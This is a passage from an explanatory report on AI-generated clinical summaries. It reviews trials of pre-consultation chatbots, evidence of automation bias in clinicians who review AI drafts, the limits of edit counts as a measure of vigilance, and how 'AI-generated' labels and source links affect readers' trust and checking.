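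The trial's three primary outcomes were the length of the consultation, the specialist's rating of how much the report helped, and the patient's rating of how easy it was to communicate. All three favored PreA.

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Helpfulness of the report (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

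Help from staff made no significant difference to any of them. Patients who used PreA alone also rated the physician's attentiveness and their own satisfaction higher, though they knew which group they were in. The difference in helpfulness was almost inevitable, because the specialists' report on patients without PreA contained only their age and sex.

Consultations were 76 seconds shorter, but patients had spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot first. The specialists read each PreA report for about 15 seconds, compared with four seconds for the control report. Participating physicians saw 28.5 patients per shift and similar colleagues outside the trial saw 24.8, but this comparison was not randomized. The trial didn't measure whether the diagnoses were correct or whether patients recovered.

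### Did the specialists adopt what PreA wrote?

Tao and colleagues tested for this with 876 of the specialists' own notes, 576 from patients who had used PreA and 300 from patients who had not. They trained a classifier on two thirds of the notes to recognize which group a note came from, and tried it on the rest. It scored an F1 of 0.57. F1 combines the share of "PreA" guesses that were right (precision) with the share of PreA notes that the classifier found (recall):

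F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier had learned nothing useful. Since 66% of the notes came from PreA patients, coin flips would give a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of about 0.57. Tao and colleagues also found no significant differences when they compared history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately. They call the classifier's result compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

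Expert raters scored PreA's histories at 4.73 out of 5 and the physicians' at 2.93. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, because notes that reproduced PreA's text would probably have stood out. But the trial deliberately made copying difficult by having the specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so they could not paste it into their notes.

The test could easily have missed an influence on a decision. The separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatments only counted how many each note contained. If a specialist would have diagnosed asthma but wrote "bronchitis" after reading PreA's report, the count would still be one. The classifier did use the text, but it had to find a pattern across 24 fields of medicine, and a changed diagnosis in a few patients might not produce one. Depending on the topic, roughly a quarter to a third of the PreA patients also had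 no physician's entry to compare with the report. And a note doesn't show which questions the specialist skipped to finish 76 seconds sooner.

PreA's reports and the specialists' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and rarely disagreed, with most of the remainder blank. They may have agreed because both were right independently or because the specialists followed PreA's suggestion. PreA wrote no reports for the control patients, so the trial can't show how often they would have agreed if the specialists hadn't seen the reports. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features, which suggests that the diagnoses had some effect on their thinking.

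In the AMIE study, physicians and nurse practitioners returned surveys on 60 visits. In 16, they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary. In 57% of the other 44, they thought the patient's chat with AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group, and clinicians may misjudge what influenced them. The survey also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. A clinician who relied on AMIE's top suggested diagnosis would often have been wrong, because it was right in only 55 of 98 cases, although the full list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88.

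## Automation bias in people who review AI summaries

Hospitals and government agencies that use AI summaries usually expect a professional to read each one and correct its mistakes. One reason this may not work is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. It can lead to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong output, such as prescribing 5 mg of apixaban because the summary lists that dose when the chart lists 2.5 mg. An omission error is failing to act because the output left something out, as when a surgeon plans an operation as if the patient still took a blood thinner because the summary doesn't mention that the patient stopped in May.

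### Anchoring and reasonable trust

Anchoring is the pull of whatever a person sees first. It doesn't require a machine, since a doctor can anchor on a colleague's note or on their own first guess. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common way to measure how far advice moves someone. A person makes an initial estimate *I*, receives advice *A*, and gives a final answer *F*:

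weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving halfway toward honest, independent advice is generally rational, so a weight of 0.5 isn't necessarily a sign of bias. They add that people typically move only about 30% of the way.

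A stricter measure of automation bias counts cases in which someone who was right alone became wrong after seeing wrong AI output. In a study that used this measure, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting mistakes larger. Some of the 7% may be ordinary variation, because an expert who looks at the same image twice won't always give the same answer.

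Accepting output without checking it can also be reasonable. In the pilot reported in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on AI summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. If one statement in 100 is wrong and each check takes a minute, a reader who checks everything will spend an average of 100 minutes for each error found. That is probably worthwhile for doses of blood thinners, but not for the years of old appendectomies.

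To separate bias from reasonable trust, researchers need to measure at least how often people accept wrong output and how often they reject correct output. In this invented example, three readers each review 100 statements, 10 of which are wrong.

| Reader | Wrong statements accepted | Right statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
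| Checks carefully | 2 of 10 | 3 of 90 |

The random reader can't tell right from wrong, and has deleted 18 correct statements along with two wrong ones. Yet by the first rate alone, this reader looks more vigilant than the one who accepts everything. Neither rate covers omissions, so researchers also have to count how many of the missing facts the reader noticed.

Physicians sometimes make too little use of good output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions or not asked the model the right questions.

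Few studies report both rates, though the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* comes close. For the most serious alerts, researchers recorded how good the AI's advice was, whether the clinician followed it, and whether an expert panel thought the clinician was justified in doing so.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.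 Sánchez concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a later trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Three blinded physicians graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

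| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These figures are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the reasoning score dropped by about 28 points on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may not have seen the errors.

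The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of good advice. The 14-point gap combines both, because a physician who noticed and ignored the planted errors would still have lacked the correct answers that the control group received. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that 20 hours of training didn't prevent the drop, but not whether the training helped.

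More experienced physicians may be better at resisting wrong AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. For laypeople, explanations from a language model improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, and the physicians' accuracy held steady. Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

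### From advice to summaries

In all of these experiments, the AI gave advice, and participants could compare its conclusion with the image or case description in front of them. A doctor who reads only a summary can't make that comparison, because the AI has also selected the facts the doctor sees. If the record says "MS", meaning mitral stenosis, and the summary says "multiple sclerosis", a doctor could reason correctly from the summary and still reach the wrong conclusion.

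*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify. Verifying a summary can mean searching hundreds of notes, so errors in summaries could be harder to resist than errors in advice. The experiments planted wrong suggestions but didn't test omissions, although current summarizers seem to omit information more often than they invent it.

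Other differences could make summaries safer. A physician who has treated a patient for a week brings their own knowledge to the discharge summary, and a summary often doesn't tell them what to do. The experiments used many more errors than a good tool would make. Frequent errors gave participants more opportunities to go wrong, but may also have made them suspicious, in which case people would catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use. The experiments are good evidence that trained professionals can follow fluent but wrong output. However, their percentages don't predict how many errors a summary's reader will miss.

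### Reviewing AI drafts in hospitals

Studies of summaries mostly test a different task, in which a doctor edits an AI draft before it enters the record. In the NYU Langone pilot by Small and colleagues, ten junior doctors edited 100 pairs of summaries, each with one written by a physician and one drafted by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had ten minutes to read each chart and three minutes for each summary, and they didn't know who had written it. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians'.

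Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written them. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in confabulations, which the study defined to include fabrications and other factual errors. They preferred the version that began as a physician's draft in 52 comparisons, usually only slightly, and the one that began as an AI draft in 19.

The editors didn't know which drafts came from AI, so unless they guessed from the style, they can't have trusted a draft because a machine wrote it. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* nevertheless presents the extra errors as a reason to worry about automation bias. The editors may have found the AI's prose more convincing, or the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. Small and colleagues report that the tool's method, summarizing notes and then summarizing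 those summaries, often put events in the wrong order. The senior physicians rated only the edited versions, so the pilot can't show what share of the errors the editors caught.

Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that the editors had ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart, which may not have been enough to detect subtle errors.

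*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a pediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of which had AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of these drafts, removing 18 of 22 unsupported additions but correcting only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

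With only 22 errors of each kind, and assuming the errors were independent, clinicians' true success rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A doctor who has just seen a child may notice a symptom in the summary that the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where the doctor expects a medical term, and a doctor who already knows what the abbreviation meant may overlook the mistake. The family's own doctor, who wasn't there, would then read the wrong term as fact.

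The remaining errors don't seem to have been very dangerous. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records for physicians, and families understood the documents about equally well in both groups. However, finding no serious discrepancies in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Other trials show that review can improve a draft considerably. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomized physicians at a Kyoto eye department to write documents themselves or edit drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model. Seventeen physicians completed the trial, which used six simulated patients. Experts who didn't know how each document had been produced rated its overall quality from 0 to 10.

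| Document | Unedited AI draft | Written by physician | AI draft edited by physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Experts rated the edited drafts higher than physicians' own writing, but the difference was statistically significant only for referral letters, not for discharge summaries. Only one expert rated each case, and the overall scores don't show how many factual errors the physicians missed. Still, the edited drafts were clearly better than the unedited ones, so these physicians weren't just signing what the model wrote.

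Editing can also remove useful content. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea write notes with and without an AI assistant. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, raters scored manual notes 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, edited AI drafts 4.23 and unedited drafts 4.34. The physicians may have deleted correct information that a later reader would want, which would count as rejecting correct output, or they may have cut details that nobody needed.

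### Why edit counts do not measure vigilance

Hospitals can easily count edits by using software to compare the draft with the signed version. A low count may mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it carefully, and a high count may mean that the reviewer found many errors or disliked the style.

The size of an edit also has little to do with its importance. Small and colleagues counted the fewest characters an editor would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. Correcting "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" adds two characters. Their editors averaged 617 character changes per AI summary, so an editor who missed the dose but made every other change would score only 0.3% lower.

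Large edits may not correct any errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians turned paragraphs into bullet points, moved surgical history to its own section and cut repeated text. They also corrected names, doses and details of tests, but a count of changed characters does not distinguish these corrections from the reformatting.

Small and colleagues also used a language model to measure how much each edit changed the meaning of the whole summary. The average change was 2.4% for AI drafts and 4.9% for physicians' drafts. This measure ignores some reformatting, but it has a similar weakness, because a vital correction may barely affect the score. For example, changing "multiple sclerosis" to "mitral stenosis" in a 280-word summary leaves most of the text unchanged.

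The pediatric trial shows how misleading an edit count can be. A hospital that tracked only edits would have seen that clinicians changed 83% of the drafts and might have concluded that they were reviewing carefully, without knowing that 16 wrong expansions remained. Measuring vigilance requires knowing which errors were in the draft before review, either by checking it against the source record or by planting errors.

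Reviewers' own accounts are easier to collect but less reliable. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who used AI for documentation at least weekly. These users estimated that they checked 70% of outputs line by line, and 64% said they had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). The survey can't show whether trust reduced checking or whether people who checked less found fewer reasons for distrust.

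### What the reviewer sees first

In the Columbia experiment, clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. Xu calls this a form of automation bias, but anchoring could also produce it. Researchers could distinguish the two by showing all participants the same suggestion before they form a view and telling half of them that it came from a colleague.

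Columbia DBMI gives no figure for this effect. The harm is also hard to judge, since physicians remained accurate overall even when the advice was wrong. Deferring more to an AI that is usually right can improve some decisions while making others worse.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how product ratings changed when people read an AI summary before or after customer reviews. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with a description, an AI summary of its customer reviews and four of those reviews. Half the participants saw the summary before the reviews and half saw it after. The researchers edited the summaries to make them positive or negative, so some contradicted the reviews. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after each new piece of information.

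The summary moved participants' attitude to the product about 0.9 points in its own direction when they read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, so coming second doesn't fully explain the summary's weaker effect. When the two conflicted, participants moved more toward the reviews.

This result is encouraging for professionals who read the source record after a summary, because the source can correct a false first impression. But the participants had to look at the reviews, and they had only four to read. A doctor with 400 notes may stop at the summary. The participants' task, choosing a dog leash for a friend, also required no expertise, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals.

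Participants also underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The summary changed their attitude more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, since people can be swayed by something they find unhelpful. Still, the result is a reason to doubt professionals who say a summary didn't affect their decision, as the British asylum caseworkers did.

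When reviewers have other information to work from, a simple remedy for automation bias is to show them the summary after they make an initial judgment. A doctor could see the patient first, write down a likely diagnosis and then open the summary. The delay doesn't help someone who needs the summary to decide which parts of the record to read.

### Does human review make labels unnecessary?

Some disclosure laws exempt AI text that a professional has reviewed. The argument for relying on review in this way is roughly:

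1. A qualified professional reviews every AI summary before anyone relies on it.
2. The reviewer knows the source record well enough to recognize mistakes.
3. The reviewer corrects the mistakes that could cause harm.
4. Once a summary is correct, a provenance label has nothing useful to add.

The Romanian survey is evidence against the first premise, at least where staff use public chatbots on their own initiative. Regular users estimated that they left about 30% of outputs without a line-by-line check. A hospital could do better by building review into its software, but the software can usually confirm only that someone signed off.

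The second premise is most plausible for a doctor who has just treated the patient. It is less plausible for NYU's editors, who had ten minutes to learn about a stranger. It fails when professionals use a summary because they can't read the record, as they then have little to compare the summary with.

The best evidence for the third premise is that review improved the drafts in the Kyoto trial and that there were no serious discrepancies in the pediatric trial. But the clinicians in the pediatric trial left most of the wrong expansions in place, and nothing in the results suggests they would have been more likely to catch one that changed a diagnosis. Reviewers' skills may also decline. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes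 over the same period could explain some of that decline, and finding growths is a different skill from checking text.

The fourth premise would be doubtful even if reviewers were perfect at finding mistakes. Suppose a reviewer approves a summary that says "penicillin allergy" because the chart's allergy list says the same. The next doctor still doesn't know that nobody ever tested for the allergy. The reviewer's signature doesn't show this, or whether the review took ten seconds or ten minutes.

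A defender of review could object that a doctor who skims a summary will skim its labels too. The objection is serious for a general notice that AI wrote the text, because the notice doesn't identify any particular statement to question. It is less convincing against a source link, which can make review faster. After the pilot, NYU Langone kept its physicians as reviewers and worked with the software's vendor to link the facts in each AI draft to the notes behind them.

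## What the label "AI-generated" does to judgment

An AI-authorship label can lead readers to trust a summary less because they think AI makes mistakes, trust it more because they think AI is thorough and neutral, or check it more carefully. Only more careful checking improves decisions by itself. Lower trust helps when a statement is wrong but does harm when it is right, higher trust does the reverse, and the label doesn't show which statements are wrong.

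### One label on 100 statements

In a hypothetical example, an AI summary contains 90 correct statements and 10 wrong ones. Without a label, a reader accepts 90% of each kind because the wrong statements look like the correct ones. A label makes the reader warier, so they accept only 70% of each kind.

| | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted | Share of accepted statements that are right |
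|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Label lowers trust | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 90% |
| Label prompts 20 checks | 81 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 92% |

A reader who loses trust rejects two more wrong statements but also 18 more right ones, so the statements they still accept are no more reliable than before. In the last row, the reader instead looks up 20 of the statements they would have accepted. On average, 18 of these are right and two are wrong, so the reader rejects the two and keeps the 18.

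The danger of wrong statements justifies lower trust for this reader only if accepting a wrong statement does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one (18 ÷ 2). In that case, the reader would do even better to reject the whole summary, since it contains only nine right statements for every wrong one.

A label can help readers tell good statements from bad only if it varies with quality, but one that does can help a great deal. If 10 of 100 statements were wrong and software marked 20, including eight of the wrong ones, a reader who rejected the marked statements would be left with 78 right statements and two wrong ones.

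Real readers may do somewhat better than the one in the example. A warier doctor may suspect the statements that already looked odd, such as multiple sclerosis in a list of heart problems. The label can also help someone choose between documents if AI-generated ones are less accurate on average, as they were in the UCSF comparison of discharge summaries, but it wouldn't show which sentences contained the extra errors.

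### Lower ratings without better decisions

In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made both groups' diagnoses less accurate, whichever label it had.

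A study of political messages found something similar. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants believed the labels. The participants were lay readers, however, and "expert AI model" may sound more impressive than a plain "AI-generated". Хусаинов (2026) reports in a Russian medical news article, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, that a wrong detail in a summary can distort people's memory of an event, whoever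 they think wrote the summary.

Readers with relevant expertise don't always mark AI text down. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge abstracts of papers in that field. Some abstracts were the originals, some had been edited by a small 2024 model, and the rest had been written by the same model from the full papers. The researchers told half the participants which kind they were reading and asked the other half to guess. The guesses were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would give with three options.

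On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in the fully AI-written abstracts averaged 0.54 among readers who knew about the AI and 0.51 among those who had to guess. Trust in the originals averaged 0.78 with disclosure and 0.38 without, and trust in the AI-edited abstracts averaged 0.83 with disclosure and 0.28 without. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that transparency itself drives trust. Their figures also fit a narrower explanation, that readers trusted an abstract more when they learned a person had worked on it, while learning that AI had written all of it made almost no difference. Both explanations are tentative because the significance tests compare each average with zero, not the two groups with each other.

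Also, the comparison group had to guess who wrote the text, which isn't quite the same as simply reading it without a label. People who have to guess start looking for clues, and that group's comments were often about tone and grammar. A doctor who opens an unlabeled summary during a ward round probably doesn't think about authorship at all.

All the labels in that study were true. A stricter test puts both labels on the same text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments of this kind by Fiedler and Döpke on German thesis texts, in which evaluators favored the version labeled as human even when the label was false. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a study of licensed mental health clinicians, gives weaker evidence of the same preference. The clinicians judged unlabeled psychological advice, and their guesses about who wrote it were close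 to chance. They rated the advice more highly when they believed an expert had written it. This may be a bias against AI, or the clinicians may have assumed that the advice they liked came from an expert.

Few experiments of this kind seem to have involved lawyers or judges. They may react differently from doctors, since lawyers expect a brief to be one-sided and are used to discounting a text because of who wrote it.

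### The penalty on disclosed AI use

Disclosure can also harm the reputation of the person who used the AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) replaced the blanket label with a percentage. They recruited 261 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site to read mostly ordinary writing, such as apologies, diary entries, news reports and tutorials. Participants first rated the author of a text. The researchers then told them that AI had written a certain share of it, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the supposedly AI-written sentences and asked for the ratings again. AI had actually written every text, and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random.

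Participants generally found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable after learning that the author had used AI. The drop was largest for social and personal writing, and smaller among people who knew more about AI. Many people would think less of a friend who used AI to write a thank-you letter, but a hospital summary doesn't express anyone's feelings. Readers may therefore judge a doctor who discloses AI use less harshly than they would that friend, and correct treatment by the next doctor matters more to a patient than this judgment.

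The percentage of a summary written by AI is also a poor guide to its accuracy. A summary could be completely correct even if AI wrote 95% of it, or have a wrong dose in the only 5% that AI wrote. Highlighting can direct readers to the AI's sentences, but this helps only if those sentences are more likely to be wrong. This experiment couldn't test that because its highlights were random.

If people lose others' respect by disclosing their use of AI, they have a reason to hide it. Readers would then see labels mainly on text from honest authors and from software that adds the label automatically. Hospitals can avoid part of this problem by having the record system apply the label, as HL7's guide requires, but that doesn't cover text that a doctor pastes in from a public chatbot.

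### Do readers check labeled text more carefully?

The most direct evidence that labels affect judgment comes from a study of news readers. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, some had one line about the AI, and some had a paragraph that described what the AI did, confirmed that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source.

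Readers used more tokens when they saw a one-line disclosure, and more still when they saw a detailed one. The one-line disclosure did this without lowering trust, as a good label should. The detailed disclosure lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe, even though it mentioned human review. Perhaps readers took the longer explanation as a sign of something to worry about.

Spending a token showed readers only the logo of the original news organization and the headline of its article. They couldn't compare the two texts, so the study is evidence of more interest in the source, but not of better error detection. In interviews, participants said they looked up sources mainly because the topic interested them, and trust was the second reason. Everyone read articles without disclosures in the first session, so some of the later increase may have come from getting used to the tokens.

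Hazra and colleagues tested a task closer to a professional's work. They gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to improve, along with the research findings each abstract should describe. GPT-4o had written some of the abstracts, and the papers' authors had written the others. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their edited version, and only some knew where their abstracts had come from.

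When participants weren't told the source of the abstracts, they edited the human-written ones more than the AI-written ones, which they found more readable. Disclosing the source narrowed the gap, mainly because participants edited the human-written abstracts less, and had only a small effect on how much they edited the AI-written ones. If the label had made people scrutinize AI text, they would probably have edited it noticeably more, though careful readers may also check a sentence and leave it alone. The abstracts contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether the label helped anyone find a mistake.

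General warnings have a similar weakness. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning that AI makes mistakes reduced people's trust in the AI system but not their reliance on the misleading articles they then read. Someone can agree that AI is unreliable and still believe a particular paragraph because nothing in it looks wrong.

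### A label that varies with the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested a label that changes with the text. They asked 81 lay people to read short passages about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some true and some fabricated, and rate each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Each participant saw one passage without a label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with a sidebar showing how many of its claims had support, such as "5/5 claims verified". The table gives the average ratings and the topics each average covers.

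| | Fabricated passages | True passages |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) |
| Sidebar with verified claims | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) |

Without the banner, participants could not tell the true passages from the fabricated ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the banner was a crude warning that made people discount accurate text too, but the true passages scored higher with the banner than without it. At face value, the banner helped readers tell true from false, which it shouldn't be able to do when it is identical on every passage.

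The passages' topics are a more likely explanation. Every true passage without a label was about quantum computing, and so was every fabricated passage with the banner. If lay readers find claims about quantum computing harder to believe than claims about tea, they would rate both groups of passages low regardless of the banner. The experiment therefore can't separate the banner's effect from the subject's.

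Apart from any difference in topic, the sidebar probably had a much larger effect because the researchers set it by hand so that it was always correct, which gave participants the answer. The result shows that lay people will use a clear signal about evidence if they have one, but not that software can produce that signal.

The researchers tested an automatic version of the score on 200 AI answers. Given a random true answer and a random false one, it ranked the true one higher about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Counting only the supporting evidence did no better than chance, partly because many sources repeat popular misconceptions. A sidebar using this score would have shown many readers a false answer labeled as well supported, and they might have believed it more firmly than they would have with no label.

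### Fabricated abstracts and polished prose

Physicians can be poor at recognizing false AI text. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which 20 emergency medicine and trauma surgery physicians at four German hospitals each read four medical abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false ones with plausible explanations.

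The physicians said they would act on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of 40 false ones. Of the abstracts they chose to act on, 57% were accurate, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked at random. They may have had some ability to tell accurate abstracts from false ones, but with only 80 ratings, the margin of error just includes no ability at all. They were also only stating an intention, and a doctor with a real patient might look up the study first.

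An AI-authorship label could not have helped the physicians choose between the four abstracts, because all four would have carried it if labeled correctly. It could have made them act on fewer abstracts, including fewer of the accurate ones. They needed to know whether each claim came from a real study, and the label doesn't show that.

Yesil blames polished writing, which is plausible, but the study had no badly written abstracts for comparison. The physicians rated the true and false abstracts nearly equally for structure and grammar, so neither quality could have helped them spot the false ones. They rated the abstracts they would act on higher for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. However, a physician who already believes an abstract may be more inclined to call it precise and well structured.

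Good prose used to be modest evidence of competence, because writing well took education and effort. As Zhang and colleagues point out, language models have made it almost effortless, but readers still rely on it. One participant in their study judged the passages by "how the text was worded and flowed." Experts can do the same. A reader in Akpinar and colleagues' study attributed an AI-written abstract to a well-educated researcher, while others took awkward phrasing in human-written abstracts as a sign of AI.

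*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports that 300 participants couldn't reliably tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. They rated AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers. Familiarity with technology may not help much. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that it did not stop people from believing false AI-generated medical information.

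When a language model summarizes a hurried note and a specialist's typed report, it puts both into the same smooth sentences, and labeling the summary "AI-generated" doesn't show readers which parts came from which.

### The case for labeling anyway

The best practical argument for the label is that it can trigger a checking procedure. A hospital could require doctors to open the source record for every allergy, blood thinner and dose before acting on an AI summary. The label would work even if a doctor had no opinion about AI, because the doctor would know from it which rule applied. The label is most useful where AI summaries are mixed with human ones. If AI wrote every summary in the hospital, the rule could apply to all summaries and the label would add little.

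Researchers can test the label's effect by planting errors in summaries and randomly assigning readers to see them with no label, with a label, or with a label and a checking rule. They should also include a group with the rule but no label, because the rule alone might account for any improvement. If readers given only the label catch no more errors than readers given neither, any benefit from the label depends on combining it with the rule.

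Labels also support accountability. Suppose a hospital discovers that a software update has been expanding "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" in cardiology notes. Labels would let staff find and correct the AI summaries from that period without also searching the ones physicians wrote. Researchers could test this by giving staff a known fault and measuring how many affected summaries they find and how long it takes. Labels could also weaken accountability, because a doctor who signs a labeled summary may feel that its mistakes belong to the machine. An experiment could test for this by comparing how many planted errors reviewers miss with and without the label on the draft.

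The argument that people have a right to know when a summary is AI-generated doesn't depend on labels improving decisions. An asylum seeker may reasonably want to know that AI summarized their interview, or a patient that it summarized their chart, even if the outcome would have been the same. An experiment can show whether people understand a label and want one, but not whether they are entitled to it.

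People differ on how much disclosure they want. About two thirds of the participants in Prajod and colleagues' study preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it was the one that lowered trust, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option to see more. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, 39% of readers belonged to a group that strongly favored disclosure and 35% to a group that tended to disagree that authors should always disclose AI use. Some readers in the second group saw AI as an ordinary writing tool and thought a label would only distract from the content.

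## Links from each statement to its source

Unlike an AI-authorship label, which applies to a whole text, a source link applies to a single statement. Its usefulness to the reader depends on how developers build it, because some methods often link to a passage that supports only part of the statement or none of it.

### Three ways to build a link

One way to link a statement to its source is to have the model copy passages from the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions from four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. After each claim, the model adds a short quotation and names the section it came from. Ordinary software can then search that section for the quotation, which exposes any wording the model changed or made up.

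A model can also cite as it writes by putting the number of a document or passage after each statement. This is easy to set up, but the model predicts the number just as it predicts the words, so the citation can be wrong even when the sentence is right.

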